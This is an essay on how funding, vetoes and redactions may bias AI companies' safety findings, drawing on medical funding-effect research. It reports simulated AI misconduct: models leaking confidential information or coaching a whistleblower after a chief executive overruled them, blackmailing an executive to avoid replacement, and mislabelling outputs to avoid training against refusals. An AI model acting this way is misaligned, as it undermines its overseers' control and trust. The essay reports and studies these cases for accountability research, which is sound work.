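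A reviewer's financial ties to the company matter too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is harder to class as independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

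A veto can distort the public record even if each published review is honest. If a company received ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoed two of the critical ones, the share of critical reviews that readers see would fall from 40% to 25%. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

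Anthropic had the same power over the October 2026 review of the misalignment section of its August report, but didn't use it or redact anything. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't censor them, but much weaker evidence that they saw everything relevant, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. A reader can judge whether the evidence in the report supports that claim, but can't tell whether the company left out a worrying test.

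Giving reviewers the underlying records can reveal gaps in a company's own search, sometimes before the reviewers have read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that had found three hacking incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The original search's error favoured the company, but it could plausibly have been an honest mistake, because the search had relied on an AI agent to get through the material quickly.

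Both companies have since begun to let assessors work on their premises. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, who can publish without facing a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require some redactions. OpenAI's chief executive had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, which places six people at OpenAI for four months but limits what they can see.

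| Review | What the reviewers can see | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | The report, private supporting documents and answers to questions | Veto or redact |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on the August report | The internal report only | Veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Require some redactions |
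| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Refuse further access, request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | Request redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |

A company's right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto, as it did when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of the company's research pace. The harm is smaller if readers know whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Transluce will report which requests for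 access OpenAI declined.

Better access helps outsiders detect biased findings more than overridden ones. An assessor with the transcripts can check whether a test measured what the company said it measured. But the evidence of an override is often an employee's account. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that the chief executive had read a warning and laughed, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

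Transluce's terms could make a later override easier to prove. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a finding is alarming and OpenAI launches the model anyway, there will be a record that the committee was warned. The public may have to wait to read that finding, though, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

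## Can patterns across many studies reveal bias?

METR and Transluce each examine a company's results from the inside, a few tests at a time. That can expose a faulty calculation or a missing test, but an honest, competent study can still exist only because a company expected a favorable result. To detect that kind of bias, an outsider has to compare many studies funded by interested parties with many that were not.

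Medical researchers who make this comparison often find a **funding effect**, in which studies paid for by an interested party favour that party more often than other studies do.

### How researchers measure a funding effect

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a typical method. Analysts collect trials of one class of drugs, group them by declared funding, and compare the outcomes. They can count favourable results, meaning that the data favoured the drug, or favourable conclusions, meaning that the authors praised it. They can also check how often papers' conclusions match their results, to detect spin, meaning favourable conclusions drawn from poor results.

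Suppose 76 of 100 sponsored trials favour the drug, compared with 60 of 100 independent ones. The risk ratio is 1.27 (76% divided by 60%). If both groups tested equally good drugs, something other than drug quality must explain about 16 of the sponsored successes. Nobody could identify those 16 by reading the papers, because each looks like an ordinary success.

But the sponsored trials may have tested better drugs. A company that pays for a large trial only after promising early results will have more successes than a university that tests drugs that are unlikely to work, even if both report everything honestly. The comparison is therefore most convincing when both groups of researchers ask the same question about the same drug.

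A funding effect can't reveal an override. If the invented company's chief executive reads the accurate figure of 9%, launches the product anyway and lets the team publish it, the company's paper will agree with the university's. A company could do this with every product and show no funding effect. Suppression, however, adds to a funding effect because it removes unfavourable studies from the count.

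### Drugs and medical devices

Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers of this kind in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review of medical evidence published by Cochrane. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials. A ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
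|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The evidence on harms is the most relevant to safety findings, but it is also the weakest. The interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report favourable results on harms much less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often. The review is good evidence that sponsored studies more often report that a product works, but it leaves the question of safety largely open.

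The usual checks of a study's methods would not have caught the difference. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". An AI company's findings may likewise be biased even if an outside reviewer finds nothing wrong with its methods.

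More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials may attract more citations, which would raise both figures. The comparison also doesn't include trials without industry funding.

### Studies of drinks

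Nutrition research shows larger differences, but from far fewer studies. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had paid for the work, and a third classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions.

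None of the experiments funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with full industry funding as with none. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 46, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

Lesser and colleagues also explain why a pattern across studies can point to the influence of funding rather than ordinary human bias. Scientists' biases tend to cancel out over time, because one may build a career on a theory and another on debunking it, whereas a sponsor's interest always pushes in the same direction.

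Funding from competitors can bias findings against a product. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, looked at 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by sweetener makers reached conclusions that favoured sweeteners, while all four funded by the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews without known industry funding, 15 were favourable.

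Each industry group had only four reviews, so these figures can't give a precise estimate. The classification also took some judgement, since Mandrioli and colleagues counted an inconclusive review as favourable and couldn't classify the results of 12 reviews. But declared funding missed many financial ties, since 13 of the 31 reviews had authors with ties to the food industry that they hadn't disclosed in the article. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 22 reviews whose authors had such ties, disclosed or not, and in only one of the other nine.

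### Trials that never reached a journal

A funding effect doesn't show whether sponsors hid bad studies or made them look good. To separate the two, an outsider needs a list of every study, including unpublished ones. For antidepressants, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list, because companies seeking drug approval must report all their mid- and late-stage trials.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only three were reported accurately. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared successful, although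 the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

The 22 missing trials may be suppressed findings, and the 11 misleading papers look like biased ones. But the group couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The files also don't show what a company's executives decided after reading a disappointing result, so they can't be used to identify an override.

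The problem has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. In the meantime, journals and lawmakers had begun requiring researchers to register trials and report their results. Those rules may well have helped, though comparing older and newer drugs can't prove it. The problem could still be severe. For vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, journals published both successful trials but none of the five failures.

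### Accurate results, convenient questions

A sponsor who chooses the questions can get favourable results even when the record is complete and accurate. Mandrioli and colleagues cite research on trials comparing cholesterol-lowering statins with each other, in which the results tended to favour the sponsor's statin. Two rival companies could both get such results without misreporting a number, for example if each tested a high dose of its own drug against a low dose of the other's. Similarly, the invented chatbot company could truthfully report that its product gives fewer dangerous answers than a rival's two-year-old model.

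Social media research has similar problems, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Meta has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, vote and live longer. These findings may all be true and still give a misleading picture of the platform as a whole. Facebook employees also published a study of a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. It seems unlikely that the company's first attempt worked, so it probably left some failures unpublished.

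Their essay also criticises experiments in which people leave a platform for a few weeks. If depression or extremism builds up over years, a short break may not undo it, so even an honestly run experiment can find little harm. These examples make a funding effect in technology research plausible, but the essay covers too few studies to measure one.

### What AI companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues measured how often AI researchers write about different subjects, rather than what they find. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Company research concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended)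 and on testing, mostly before launch. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias.

They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and behaviours, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap is small and varies a lot by subject. The table shows their counts divided by each group's total output, after adjusting for shared authorship.

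| Subject of the keywords | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasive, addictive or flattering behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |

Companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, relative to their output. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company's commercial interest can also lead it to study a danger. The gap in medicine is harder to interpret because only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety and reliability research. Universities with medical schools may simply write more about medicine.

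Specialisation explains much of the rest, because companies that train models naturally study how to train and test them. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief that the greatest danger is a future catastrophe, which draws attention away from today's products. A researcher who sincerely holds that belief could neglect addictive chatbots without any pressure from an employer.

None of the papers on behaviour, from either companies or universities, covered addiction or emotional relationships with AI. Universities have a good excuse, because their access to data is limited. The omission is more suspicious for companies, which could have studied these topics because only they have full records of how people use their chatbots.

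A company may also have studied the subject and kept the results private, which would be suppression rather than a biased choice of topic. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep its work from competitors. The survey also left out the safety tests in system cards, so companies do more safety work than the survey counted.

Thin coverage of awkward subjects is weak evidence of bias. If 80% of companies that avoid those subjects had thin coverage, and 60% of companies that don't avoid them did too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.3. A list of the studies that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons, would be much more useful.

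### Bias toward alarm

A result favours a drug company if it makes the drug look good, but it is harder to say which results favour an AI company, because frightening results can also serve the company's interests.

This question came up in July 2026 over simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) published as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. After the chief executive rejected Claude's concerns, Claude helped a hesitant employee raise the issue outside the company.

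Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome (*‘This is AI out of control’*, 2026). Shenk added that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive to say LLMs [large language models] are very dangerous". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, stressed that nobody had told Claude to leak anything or coach anyone, and asked who would be accountable for what it did.

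One transcript can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often it would. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately looked for failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models. When they ran the whistleblowing scenario 20 times on each of 13 models, the models rarely leaked confidential information themselves. One version of Claude did so three times, six other models once each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, never did. These counts exclude cases in which a model only coached a person.

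The scenario's design affected the leak rate. Opus 4.5 leaked more often in earlier versions, where the employee played a more active part. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out a real problem, since a model that leaks 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never leaking in 20 runs.

There is some direct evidence about motive. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the wish to make an impression influenced the choice of scenario. Whether it also distorted the finding depends on how Anthropic described the result. In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic said that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, a statement that a company determined to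 cause alarm might have left out.

Some of the July results were also awkward for Anthropic in particular. The researchers asked models to label whether another AI had obeyed its instructions, and told them that a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, while four rival models did so in 1% to 14%. This isn't a fair ranking, because the researchers chose examples that Claude was especially likely to care about. Still, a company that only wanted to look safer than its rivals would be odd to publish this result, though one that wanted AI in general to look dangerous might be more willing to.

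Companies also have the opposite incentive, to keep alarming results private. After Anthropic disclosed the blackmail result, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

Teams with different interests could check for bias toward alarm by running the same scenarios on the same models. If teams that benefit from alarm reported higher rates of bad behaviour than the others, they would probably be running or grading the tests differently. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer. But shared scenarios would not reveal bias in the choice of scenarios, because every team could be using the same unrealistic one. To detect that bias, each team would have to design its own scenarios, and somebody would have to compare the results with how models behave in real use.

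Anthropic's search of its transcripts for hacking incidents doesn't provide that comparison. It first screened for signs of internet access, drew largely on tests and training, and wasn't designed to show how often Claude would coach a whistleblower in a real office.

### Why the medical method is hard to use for AI

Measuring a funding effect takes many studies. An analyst would need about 130 sponsored studies and 130 independent ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 76%. Medical researchers can accumulate that many because a drug stays the same for decades. AI companies replace their models within months, and the July simulations alone covered four versions of Claude Opus. If independent teams mostly test older versions, a difference between their results and the company's may be due to the model version rather than the funding.

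Outsiders sometimes test the same model as its developer, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. But one pair of results is almost no evidence about a general pattern.

It can also be hard to decide which AI studies are independent. Lynch works at a company called Theorem but did the July research on an Anthropic fellowship, with co-authors from Anthropic, the UK institute and MATS, a research training programme. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and AI companies, so a paper's listed affiliations may not show whom its authors used to work for or hope to join. An analyst could exclude the mixed cases, but that leaves fewer studies to compare. Lesser and colleagues excluded articles with mixed or undeclared funding, which left only 76 of 206.

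The lack of a register may be the easiest of these problems to fix. AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody outside a company can count the safety tests it ran but never published. Companies could be required to register each test beforehand, naming the model, the question and the result that would count as a failure. Outsiders could then look for missing and altered results as Turner's group did, without waiting for hundreds of independent studies. The invented company could still choose to test only short conversations, but everyone could see that it hadn't registered any tests of long ones.
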